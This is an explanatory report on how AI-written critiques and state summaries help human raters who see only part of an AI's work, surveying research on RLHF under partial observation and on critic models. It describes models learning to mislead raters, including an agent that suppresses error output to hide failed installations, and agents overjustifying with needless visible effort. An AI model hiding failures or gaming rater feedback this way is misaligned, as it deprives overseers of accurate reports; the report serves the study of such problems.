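# AI-written critiques and summaries as aids for human raters who cannot see everything

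## Rating AI work that cannot be fully seen

Developers of AI systems rely on people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce, for training or for evaluation. The system being judged is the evaluated model. A rater may have to pick the better of two replies, decide whether a program is correct, or decide whether an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as computer commands) did what the user asked. Often the rater cannot see enough of the work to judge it well. One remedy is to have a model, called the assistant, write something for the rater to read alongside the work. The assistant may be the evaluated model itself or a different model.

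The assistant's text can be a critique or a state summary. A critique points out flaws in an output, and a model that writes critiques is called a critic. Given a long program, a critic might comment that one function returns the wrong value when its input list is empty, and the rater can then test that function with an empty list. A state summary briefly describes what an agent did and what resulted. After an agent has worked on a database for several hours, a summary might read: "Moved all customer records to the new server. Two of nine checks still fail. Deleted the old copy." The rater then knows to ask about the old copy without having to read thousands of lines of commands.

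### Where the judgements go, and why raters see too little

Raters matter so much because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that raters prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Developers collect human evaluations of a set of outputs, train a reward model (a separate network that imitates those evaluations), and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. They use a reward model because human time is expensive and optimisation requires far more scores than people could supply.

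In this procedure, the rater's judgement is the only measure of the work's quality. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of bad answer, the reward model learns to score such answers highly, and optimisation then produces more of them.

Raters sometimes aren't shown the material they need, and sometimes misread what they are shown. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT with web access, where users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the online content that the model had read. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so the training rewarded the wrong movement.

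At other times everything is on the screen and there is too much of it. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, raters had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ten minutes to check a program. And sometimes the rater could read every line and still not know. Lang and Forré use an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture as their example: the whole proof is there, but the rater may lack the competence to tell whether it is correct. They keep this lack of capacity apart from a lack of access to the trajectory, which is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the results it received. (They list a further difficulty that neither critiques nor summaries address: a rater who understood everything might still be unable to put a number on how much she values it.)

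A rater has partial observation when they must judge an AI's work from only part of the trajectory or its results. How broadly to apply the term to raters who lack time or expertise is a matter of taste. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper by Lang, Foote and colleagues, favoured a broad reading in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024). He argued that a chess program that can examine ten times as many continuations as its opponent in effect sees the value of positions that the opponent cannot, so having less capacity to think is much like observing less. He added that the paper contains nothing precise about this. Its theorems concern material that the rater does not observe, so applying them to a hurried or inexpert rater is an analogy, though a natural one.

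### Missed flaws and false alarms

A rater judging whether a piece of work is sound can miss a flaw by passing flawed work, or raise a false alarm by marking sound work as flawed. These errors have different consequences, and an aid that reduces one may well increase the other, so a single accuracy figure can hide how often each occurs.

Papers name these errors differently because they disagree about what counts as a "positive". Wen and colleagues define the false positive rate as how often people consider an output correct when it is wrong, so approval is their positive. In work on critics, it is more natural to treat the flaw as the thing to detect, and this report does so from here on. A reported flaw is a positive, a missed flaw is a false negative, and a false alarm is a false positive. In these terms, the rising false positive rate that Wen and colleagues measured is a rising rate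 of missed flaws.

Researchers compared models before and after RLHF on reading questions and programming problems, with people as judges. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model had learned from judgements on that same task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it had learned from general user preferences. On programming, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. Correctness barely improved in any of these set-ups. The programming case shows how this happened. Raters checked programs mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded the model during training for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. The trained model then wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the raters thought of. The models had only seven billion parameters and are now old, so the percentages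 are a poor guide to current systems. But the raters earned more for correct verdicts, and they still judged the models' answers less accurately after the models were trained than before.

### The rater's view as a mathematical object

Lang and colleagues set out to prove what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. Their model changes only the standard theory's assumption that raters see everything.

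In the standard theory an agent moves through a sequence of states, written s, and each state carries a reward. The (possibly discounted) sum of the rewards along the sequence is the return, G(s), and it stands for everything the rater cares about. The rater compares two sequences s and s′ and prefers s with probability

σ(β · (G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Boltzmann-rational model of choice. The rater sometimes picks the worse sequence, but less often when the difference in return is large, and β sets how reliable the choices are. Because σ can be inverted, the exact choice probabilities determine the difference in return between any two sequences, and so determine G up to an added constant that does not affect which behaviour is best. RLHF would therefore recover the right target if raters had a full view and made unlimited comparisons.

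Now the rater no longer sees s. An observation function O turns the states into what the rater does see, O(s), for instance a log file. Several different sequences can produce the same log. On seeing it, the rater forms a belief B about what really happened: B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she assigns to sequence s′ given that log. She then judges the log by the return she expects under that belief:

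G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′).

G_obs is the apparent return, meaning the return as it looks to the rater. She still cares about the true return, G, and still chooses in the same noisy way, but ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it recovers G_obs. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J is a policy's average true return, and J_obs is its average apparent return. Ordinary RLHF selects for high J_obs.

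The belief B can be anything, sensible or foolish, as long as its probabilities add up to one. The paper describes the rest of the model as favorable to RLHF, since the noise in real people's choices is less regular than the model assumes, and says that problems in practice can be expected to be at least as bad as the ones it derives.

The difference between how good work looks to the rater, G_obs(s), and how good it is, G(s), splits into two errors. The overestimation error E⁺(s) is max(G_obs(s) − G(s), 0), and the underestimation error E⁻(s) is max(G(s) − G_obs(s), 0). In the simplest case, where sound work is worth 1, flawed work is worth 0, and the rater's verdict is also 1 or 0, E⁺ equals 1 exactly when the rater misses a flaw, and E⁻ equals 1 exactly when she raises a false alarm. The two errors extend these concepts to work whose quality varies by degree.

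Lang and colleagues use them to define two ways in which training can go wrong, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. The rater's excess of optimism grows, and the growth goes with more reward.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J. The rater gets a fairer picture of the good work, and the work itself suffers for it.

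Emmons illustrated both for Filan with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see it while they are trying to watch television. They get better evidence that he is cleaning, but he cleans more slowly and interrupts their programme.

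Neither definition requires an intention. An agent that stumbles on the trick by trial and error, and repeats it because it earned reward, meets the definition of deceptive inflation as much as one that reasons about the rater's mind. Some readers will find "deceptive" too strong a word for that. The term is based on a published definition of deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, in a version that an observer can apply without knowing the agent's internal workings.

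### Why at least one of the failures must occur

Their central result, Theorem 4.5, concerns deterministic observations, where the same state always produces the same observation. Different states may also produce the same observation, so an observation can be ambiguous. A policy that looks best but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is truly best but does not look best.

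The proof is short. For any sequence at least one of the two errors is zero, and so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaged over everything a policy does, this becomes

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference J_obs − J grows. Because that difference equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation, it can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation by definition, and a fall in underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification.

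Only the proof that RLHF recovers G_obs requires deterministic observations. With random observations, the step from choice probabilities back to returns fails. The accounting with E⁺ and E⁻ would still hold.

Under the theorem, an overestimated policy can still be a good one. Lang and colleagues construct a small example in which RLHF selects an optimal policy that the rater overestimates, and another in which it selects a poor policy that the rater underestimates. Rating errors cause trouble when they change the ranking of policies, so a rater who overrated every policy by the same amount would do no harm.

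### When hiding an error pays

The theorem does not establish which failure occurs or when. The paper examines this through deliberately small examples in which an agent installs software and the rater reads only a log.

In the main example, the agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The drivers always install, and CUDA installs with probability p. The agent can stop after the drivers, attempt CUDA with normal logging, or attempt CUDA with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which discards error messages. With that addition, the log still shows a success but contains no trace of a failure. The drivers are worth 1 and a working CUDA another 10. A failed installation is worth −5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r, since the rater dislikes concealment.

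A log with a success message for the drivers and nothing about CUDA can now mean either that the agent stopped or that it failed and hid the failure. Let p_hide be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when she reads such a log.

| What happened | What the log contains | True return | Return as it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers succeeded | 1 | 1 − p_hide · (5 + r) |
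| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers succeeded | −4 − r | 1 − p_hide · (5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers succeeded, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed, with either command | Both succeeded | 11 | 11 |

The two CUDA commands differ only when the installation fails. An open failure looks like −4. A hidden one looks like 1 − p_hide · (5 + r). Hiding therefore earns more reward whenever

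p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so a rater who thinks there is an 80% chance that a silent log conceals a failure still trains the agent to conceal failures. This happens because the alternative is a log that shows a certain failure, while a silent log may have a harmless explanation. If the rater does not mind concealment as such (r = 0), the threshold is 1, and the agent learns to hide failures unless the rater is certain that a silent log conceals one.

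Suppose p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.5. Attempting CUDA with open logging is worth 3.5 on average, and appears to be. Attempting it with errors suppressed is worth only 3 on average but appears to be worth 4.5, so training selects the second command. The gap of 1.5 between that command's apparent and true value is entirely overestimation, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation.

The rater's belief is also wrong about the agent it produces. Once training has taught the agent to suppress errors, it always attempts CUDA, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA always means a hidden failure, and she should have put the probability of one at 100% rather than 50%. Had she believed that from the start, training would have settled on open logging, and she would never have seen such a log. Filan raised this circularity with Emmons, noting that a rater who expects deception gets an agent that goes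 out of its way to prove its honesty, while a rater who doesn't expect it gets a deceptive agent. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy would disappear for an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy, since J_obs would then equal J. They call that assumption unrealistic. Raters give their feedback while the policy is still changing.

Strong suspicion also fails when CUDA is unlikely to install (p below 1/3). The agent should then stop after the drivers, but stopping produces the silent log that a suspicious rater punishes. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.9, stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4, while an open attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 and looks like −2.5. The agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, in full view, only to show that it did not make one in secret, which is called overjustification. A trusting rater does no better, because the agent then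 learns to attempt the installation and hide any failure. In fact, for any p between zero and 1/3, no value of p_hide leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy. A suppressed attempt produces the same log as stopping when it fails and a visible success when it works, so it always looks better than stopping.

### Paying to be seen

In the companion example, the log can hide good work. The agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default the NumPy installer logs only errors, so after a successful installation the log looks just as it would if the agent had stopped after Python. A `--verbose` option records the success in a long printout, which the rater would rather not read and which carries a penalty of r. Let p again be the chance that the installation succeeds, and let p_default be the rater's trust, the probability she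 assigns to a quiet success when the log is silent. In this example, p is high enough that a quiet installation is truly best.

Verbose logging wins when trust is low, specifically when

p_default < (p · (6 − r) − 1) / 5.

For p = 0.5 and r = 1, that means trust below 0.3. The agent then produces the printout every time the installation succeeds, because a silent success would earn it too little credit. Above 0.3, the agent stops after Python and does not attempt NumPy, because the rater already gives it credit for a probable success and an attempt could only risk a visible error. The quiet installation, which the rater really wants, is not the agent's best choice at any level of trust, since it leaves the same log as doing nothing when it succeeds and looks worse when it fails.

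How bad overjustification is depends on what one wants from the agent. Filan suggested in the interview that an agent that makes an effort to keep people informed sounds rather welcome, at least to someone worried about what it might otherwise be doing. Emmons largely agreed. He described overjustification as a tax on caution but also saw something hopeful in it, because the same training that rewards hiding failures also rewards disclosing successes. The loss is small in the NumPy example, at half a point of return, but in the CUDA example with the suspicious rater it is 3.5 points, more than the drivers are worth.

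Lang and colleagues also ran ordinary RLHF on both examples with a simulated rater, over a range of penalties and beliefs. For CUDA, the agent switched from hiding to open logging exactly where the formula predicted. For NumPy, the results matched the theory except in four cases, where the agent kept using verbose logging although the theory predicted it would skip the installation. These results confirm the algebra, but they are not evidence about people, because the simulated rater was a table of probabilities.

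### Building the rater's belief into the training

If the fault lies in treating a partial view as a full one, an obvious repair is to give the learning system the rater's beliefs. When the rater approved a silent log, the system would credit the approval to the events the rater had in mind rather than to what the agent actually did. Lang and Forré point out that in the robot-hand case, a system given the rater's belief that the ball was in the hand could infer that the rater values grasping, and train for that.

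Lang and colleagues tested this on the two examples. They gave the learning system the simulated rater's exact belief B, fitted a reward function to her choice probabilities, and computed the best policy for that reward. The penalties for concealment and for the printout were both 1.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the belief built in |
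|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | Hidden failure: 0.5 | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | Hidden failure: 0.9 | Attempts CUDA openly | Stops after drivers (optimal) |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Quiet success: 0.9 | Stops after Python | Installs quietly (optimal) |
| NumPy, 0.5 | Quiet success: 0.1 | Installs with printout | Installs quietly (optimal) |

Ordinary RLHF missed the optimal policy in all four cases, and the corrected version found it in three. That is a fair proof of concept, but the theory gives no reason to expect the right answer in one of those three, the second CUDA case, and the paper attributes that success to luck.

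The reason lies in one row of the earlier table. When CUDA installs successfully, the log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's feedback on that log depends only on the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely, and each is really worth 10. A reward function that gives 110 to success with errors suppressed and −90 to success with open logging also averages 10. It predicts the same feedback from her in every comparison, so no amount of data can distinguish it from the true reward function. An agent trained on the distorted function will suppress errors at every opportunity, as the system ended up doing in the first CUDA case.

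The paper calls what remains undetermined the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the return function that average out to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation and that can arise from rewards attached to individual states. (In the paper's notation it is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the map from rewards to returns.) The second condition removes the ambiguity in the NumPy example. The rater there cannot distinguish a quiet success from an agent that stopped, but other logs, which she can read with certainty, fix the rewards of the separate states involved in stopping. Only the value of a quiet success is then unknown, and her reaction to the silent log, together with her known belief, determines it.

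When the ambiguity is zero, a small mistake about the rater's belief also leads to only a small mistake in the inferred return. When it is not zero, even a correct model of the rater does not guarantee an improvement over ordinary RLHF. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some of the return functions consistent with the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

The method is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs the rater's beliefs as numbers for every log she might see, and beliefs differ from person to person. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that a rater reads a log and forms a probability distribution over entire sequences of machine states. They instead model her beliefs about features, which are higher-level properties such as whether the ball is in the hand or whether the proof is correct. The rater then judges a piece of work by how strongly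 she believes each feature is present and how much she values it. This model also covers a rater who sees everything but misunderstands it, since her beliefs about the features can be wrong even with the full trajectory in front of her. The ambiguity remains, however, unless the rater's beliefs across all observations are varied enough to span the combinations of features that can occur. Since no one has a list of the features that a human rater actually uses, Lang and Forré propose approximating her beliefs with large pretrained models, but they had not yet tested this idea.

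A rater cannot always make up for what she doesn't see by giving cleverer feedback on the same observations. Lang and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent has three options, a, b and c, and c is the best. The outcomes of b and c look identical to the rater, while a looks different. Choosing c occasionally goes wrong and ends in a. If the rater favours the look that b and c share, ordinary RLHF settles on b, which produces that look every time. If she favours the look of a, it settles on a. Whatever she does, the agent never learns to choose c, because her feedback can depend only on what she sees, and she sees no difference between b and c.

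That is the case for giving raters more information. In the CUDA example, one accurate line stating whether the agent attempted the installation and whether it suppressed errors would let the rater distinguish the two cases that produce a silent log. It would also let her distinguish the two kinds of success, which otherwise produce the same log. A state summary can supply such a line. A critique can correct what the rater believes about material already in front of her, which is closer to what Lang and Forré model. Lang, Foote and colleagues mention other routes, including combining a few expensive ratings made with a full view and many cheap ones made without it, and asking the agent directly about the parts of the environment that matter.

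But all of this assumes that the added line is accurate. In their model, observations depend only on the state of the environment and never directly on what the agent does to influence them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption, which no longer holds once an AI writes part of what the rater reads.

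## Critics trained on critiques written by people

The most direct way to make a critic is to train a model to imitate critiques written by people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, did this at OpenAI, which later applied the idea to code with CriticGPT. The task they chose was summarising one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting or a politician's reasons for a decision. People can do this unaided in about ten minutes, which they acknowledge leaves little room for assistance to help. The experiment therefore tests whether critiques help at all, but provides less evidence about whether they help raters with tasks that are too hard for them to do alone.

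### Why checking a flaw may be easier than finding it

The method assumes that checking a stated flaw takes a rater less effort than finding it. Suppose a summary of a long article gives the wrong year for a merger. To find the error, the rater has to compare every claim in the summary with the article. If a critic points to the year and gives the right one, she only has to look up one sentence in the article.

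Saunders and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they need. Solutions to problems in the class NP may be hard to find but are quick to check. Similarly, a flaw may be hard to find but is quick to check once a critique identifies it. Confirming that an answer is sound is harder, because the rater would need to know that no valid critique of it exists, and no single check can show that. If the critic had unlimited ability, the rater could ask for its best critique and accept the answer if that critique failed. Real critics can miss flaws, so although a valid critique proves that an answer is flawed, a few bad critiques don't prove that it is sound.

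The assumption can also fail because some critiques are as hard to check as the work itself. A critique of a plan to deal with climate change may raise an economic question whose answer depends on predictions about climate change. Other flaws are hard to explain. People can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to say how, and a model might likewise recognise a bad answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. When raters want different things, every answer may be open to some critique. The most awkward problem for training is that a rater who doesn't know the truth may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a bad one.

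### One model for all the tasks

Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on several linked tasks. Their main example uses a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", which places the kingdom inside a video game, but the model's answer did not account for this.

| Task | What the model must produce | Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A summary of the story's setting | A medieval kingdom with an active, good king |
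| Critiqueability | Yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? | Yes |
| Critique | A comment that points out a flaw | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." |
| Helpfulness | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
| Refinement | A new answer that deals with the critique | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |

Raters supplied the training data in three rounds. In the first, they wrote and answered questions about passages, and the researchers trained a model on those answers. In the second, that model answered questions, and raters criticised its answers, graded each flaw from minor to critical and wrote improved answers. In the third, a retrained model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each answer, and raters marked the helpful ones. The final training set for the summarisation task contained 15,277 critiques, 31,279 critiqueability labels and 41,724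 helpfulness judgements.

In the critique round, the researchers counted an answer as flawless if the rater wrote no critique of it. A flaw the rater missed therefore entered the data as "no flaw". A model trained on such labels learns to predict whether a rater would object, which can differ from whether the answer is flawed.

The researchers used ordinary supervised learning to fine-tune a pretrained language model on all the tasks together, in one pass through the data, to predict what the human had written. They used one model for all the tasks because a separate critic might fail simply because it lacked knowledge that the answering model had. With shared weights, the critic should in principle be able to detect any mistake that the answering model can.

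A critic trained by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written, a limitation the paper acknowledges. *Critique-RL* (2025) includes an example in which a critic trained by imitation missed an error that the same critic caught after reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning from raters' ratings can reward a critic for swaying them, whereas imitation does not.

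The training format has a side effect. A critique always followed the word "Yes", in reply to the question of whether the answer had any flaws. To get a critique, the researchers supplied the "Yes" themselves, so the critic wrote one even about a perfect answer. Two scores can limit the damage. The critiqueability score is

Pr(Yes) / (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)),

computed from the model's output probabilities, and it can show whether to ask for a critique at all. The helpfulness score is the same ratio for the question of whether a given critique is valid and helpful. One summary in the paper's samples contained "principals" where it needed "principles". The critic's proposal to write "principles" scored 0.70 and its proposal to add an "l" scored 0.13. A human accepted the correction and rejected the extra letter.

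### What the critiques did for raters

For the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens. Each question came with three summaries: one by the model, an honest one by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Raters had to list as many different critiques of a summary as they could, without a time limit, and rate it from 1 to 7. Half of them worked without assistance. The others saw up to eight distinct model-written critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, which they could copy into their own lists and edit.

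Assisted raters listed about 50% more critiques in roughly the same time. Most of their critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those. The biggest increases were in minor flaws and in complaints that the summary had left something out, although raters also found more major and critical flaws. Raters listed more critiques when they saw more suggestions. In an earlier trial, they listed 0.74 critiques per answer on their own, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight.

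These figures count critiques, and a rater offered eight suggestions may accept some bad ones. The researchers therefore asked the people who had written the misleading summaries, and who knew what flaw they had hidden, to check whether other raters had found that flaw and to judge whether the other critiques were valid.

| Measure | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries in which the rater found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
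| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model summaries in which the rater found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is the paper's best evidence, because someone knew in advance what the flaw was. The introduction describes it as finding the intended critiques 50% more often. Calculated from the percentages, the increase is about two-thirds, though each percentage has a standard error of five points. Even with assistance, raters missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

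The share of valid critiques hardly changed with assistance, so raters do not seem to have accepted the model's suggestions indiscriminately. But they listed more critiques, and therefore more invalid ones. If the table's counts and shares cover the same critiques, raters listed about 0.23 invalid critiques per misleading summary without assistance and 0.39 with it.

The experiment did not measure whether raters reached the right overall verdict. It also did not measure false alarms, which would have required summaries known to be sound, and even the honestly written summaries could contain mistakes. Raters found fault with 78% of the model's summaries with assistance and 54% without it. A critic that must object to every summary could raise this figure by helping raters catch real flaws or by leading them to mark down good summaries, and the data cannot distinguish between the two.

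An earlier, abandoned experiment came closer to testing whether critiques improve raters' verdicts. Raters chose the better of two answers, and the researchers treated the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the truth. Critiques written by people produced statistically significant improvements, while the improvements from model-written critiques were small and within the noise.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

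A critic can only help with flaws it states. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether their models detected more flaws than their critiques stated, so they compared the models' ability to generate answers, tell good answers from bad ones, and critique them. They put the three abilities on one scale by measuring how good the models' answers became when they used each ability to choose between answers.

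Addition is one of their synthetic tasks, meaning tasks for which a program can produce the truth. The model adds two six-digit numbers. If it gives 1505629 as the sum of 505579 and 900050, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The comparison then works as follows:

1. For the generator score, sample one sum per question and record how often it is correct.
2. For the discriminator score, sample two sums, keep the one that looks less likely to be flawed according to the critiqueability score, and record how often it is correct.
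3. For the critique score, sample two sums and have the model criticise both. A program that knows the answer checks the critiques, and the sum without a valid critique wins.

For summaries, a person replaces the program and also considers how severe each flaw is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the generator is right 60% of the time. Both sums are then right in 36% of pairs, and exactly one is right in 48%. The choice between sums matters only in these mixed pairs. A discriminator that picks the right sum in 90% of them scores 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.90 = 79.2%. If choosing by the critiques gives the right sum in 75% of them, the critique score is 72%. The discriminator-critique gap is the difference between the two scores, 7.2 points. A positive gap suggests that the model is better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what is wrong.

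Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must choose true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The gap was negative for addition and for RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions.

A negative gap doesn't prove that the model's critiques covered every error it recognised. The checker rejects every false critique, so critiques can never make a correct sum lose to a wrong one. Suppose the critic identifies the wrong digit in 80% of wrong sums, and a coin toss decides when neither critique is valid. Critiques then settle 80% of the mixed pairs and the coin gets half of the rest right, for a total of 90%. A discriminator that is right in 85% of mixed pairs scores lower, even though the critic failed to explain a fifth of the wrong sums. The researchers suspect that the checker accounts for their negative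 gaps.

The positive gap for summaries also has more than one possible explanation. The discriminator may rely on clues that aren't flaws. The authors suggest that it could recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer's answers often attract critiques. It also learned from labels that record whether a rater objected, which may have given it an advantage because raters then judged the outcome. The critic was also at a disadvantage because only one critique was used per answer. When people saw eight critiques of each answer, the critique score rose but still seemed lower than the discriminator's.

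Another test relied less on raters finding flaws. The largest model was given an honest and a misleading summary by the same person and had to pick the honest one. Choosing by the helpfulness score of the best critique became more accurate as the model sampled more critiques, but levelled off below the accuracy of choosing by the critiqueability score. This is consistent with the model knowing about flaws it does not state in its critiques. The gap could also arise because the helpfulness score favours nitpicks over serious flaws, a possibility raised in the paper, or because people who write to mislead have recognisable habits.

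On summaries, the model's yes-or-no score ranked answers better than its written critiques did, but the data don't show why. The abstract rightly says only that large models "may still have relevant knowledge they cannot or do not articulate".

### What changes with scale

Saunders and colleagues repeated their measurements on five pretrained models of increasing capability. The share of answers in which raters found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Stronger models also produced helpful critiques of a larger share of their own flawed answers, even though the flaws in better answers might be subtler and so harder to critique. This trend was less consistent on the synthetic tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it fundamental. Their best critic was also substantially less helpful than people.

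For summaries, the discriminator-critique gap, which is the difference between a model's ability to recognise flaws and its ability to explain them, stayed roughly constant across these models. Larger models explained flaws better, but their ability to recognise flaws improved by about as much.

Larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, but small ones could not. Refining with a critique beat refining without one only when the model sampled several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. Generating several refinements without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work better still. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models could tell which of their answers on an objective task were suspect but could not repair them. They revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, and their accuracy hardly improved.

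Self-critique has stayed difficult for models. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested several models on answers by Google's PaLM-2 family. Only large models judged the answers noticeably better than chance, and even the strongest struggled to judge their own answers. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), some of the strongest critics were still worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in other models'. This complicates the case for using one model as both author and critic, since it may miss the same errors in both roles.

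### Do newer models voice the flaws they detect?

Luo and colleagues scored only whether the critic's final judgement was correct. But a critic can reach the right judgement with a worthless explanation, and raters need the explanation. *RealCritic* (2025) raises this objection to a later benchmark of the same kind, and instead scores critiques by the corrections they lead to.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted flaw, and asked which was better and why. On 245 harder pairs, another model checked the reasons behind correct verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a supporting reason for 83.3% of its correct verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 44.4%. The remaining correct verdicts don't all reflect knowledge the model left unstated, because a guess between two answers is right half the time.

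In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) showed 12 models one piece of hardware code at a time, either correct or buggy according to simulation. The models correctly flagged buggy code 1,309 times and named the real defect in 94% of those cases. The strongest models almost always named the real defect when they flagged buggy code. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them.

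The same experiment also measured false alarms, a figure the OpenAI study lacked. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Some of these false alarms occurred because models gave a verdict before working through the logic. When Mahmud had GPT-4.1 trace the logic and write its reason before its verdict, accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. In 15 responses under the original format, a model gave a verdict and then contradicted it in its explanation. Gemma 4, for instance, passed a module and then explained why it was buggy.

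Omissions are harder to detect than other errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy on Li and colleagues' harder pairs, but only 59.2% on answers that left out a necessary qualification. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were the hardest type of error for all six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Prompts aimed at omissions helped the models catch more of them but also produced more false alarms. The 2022 critic's critiques were mostly about missing content, but these are easy to write because every summary leaves something out.

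Models also point out more flaws when they are told to look for them. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), GPT-4.1 identified 73.2% of flawed premises when told to check for errors, and models generally did much worse without the instruction. Newer models still have this problem. The 11 models in *RPCBench* (2026) noticed about 52% of the flawed premises in requests for recommendations without being asked, and usually located the flaw once they had noticed it. In *MMPCBench* (2026), models that handle both images and text, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised no objection to about two-thirds of flawed inputs. Two open models reviewing manuscripts in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found 12.1% of known errors under an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify. These differences are weak evidence that models withhold what they know, since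 an instruction to check may make a model do work it would otherwise skip.

Stronger evidence has to come from inside the model, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and compare its output with what the model writes. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematical solutions in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For one model with three billion parameters, the probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one about 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure for the model's stated confidence was 67%. The probe did best on this model. For four others, its figures on new problems ranged from 72% to 85%.

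Much of such a gap may come from a badly placed threshold. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered yes every time. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, and the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The model still always answered yes because every difference fell on the "yes" side of the threshold. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a related model with eight billion parameters, the probe's ranking was less than one percentage point better than that of the output scores.

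This matters for the discriminator-critique gap, because Saunders and colleagues took their critiqueability score from the same kind of output probabilities. Choosing between two answers only requires ranking them, so a misplaced threshold could not hurt their discriminator. In some cases where the model seemed to recognise a flaw, it may only have given "yes" a slightly higher probability, without detecting any particular flaw it could have described.

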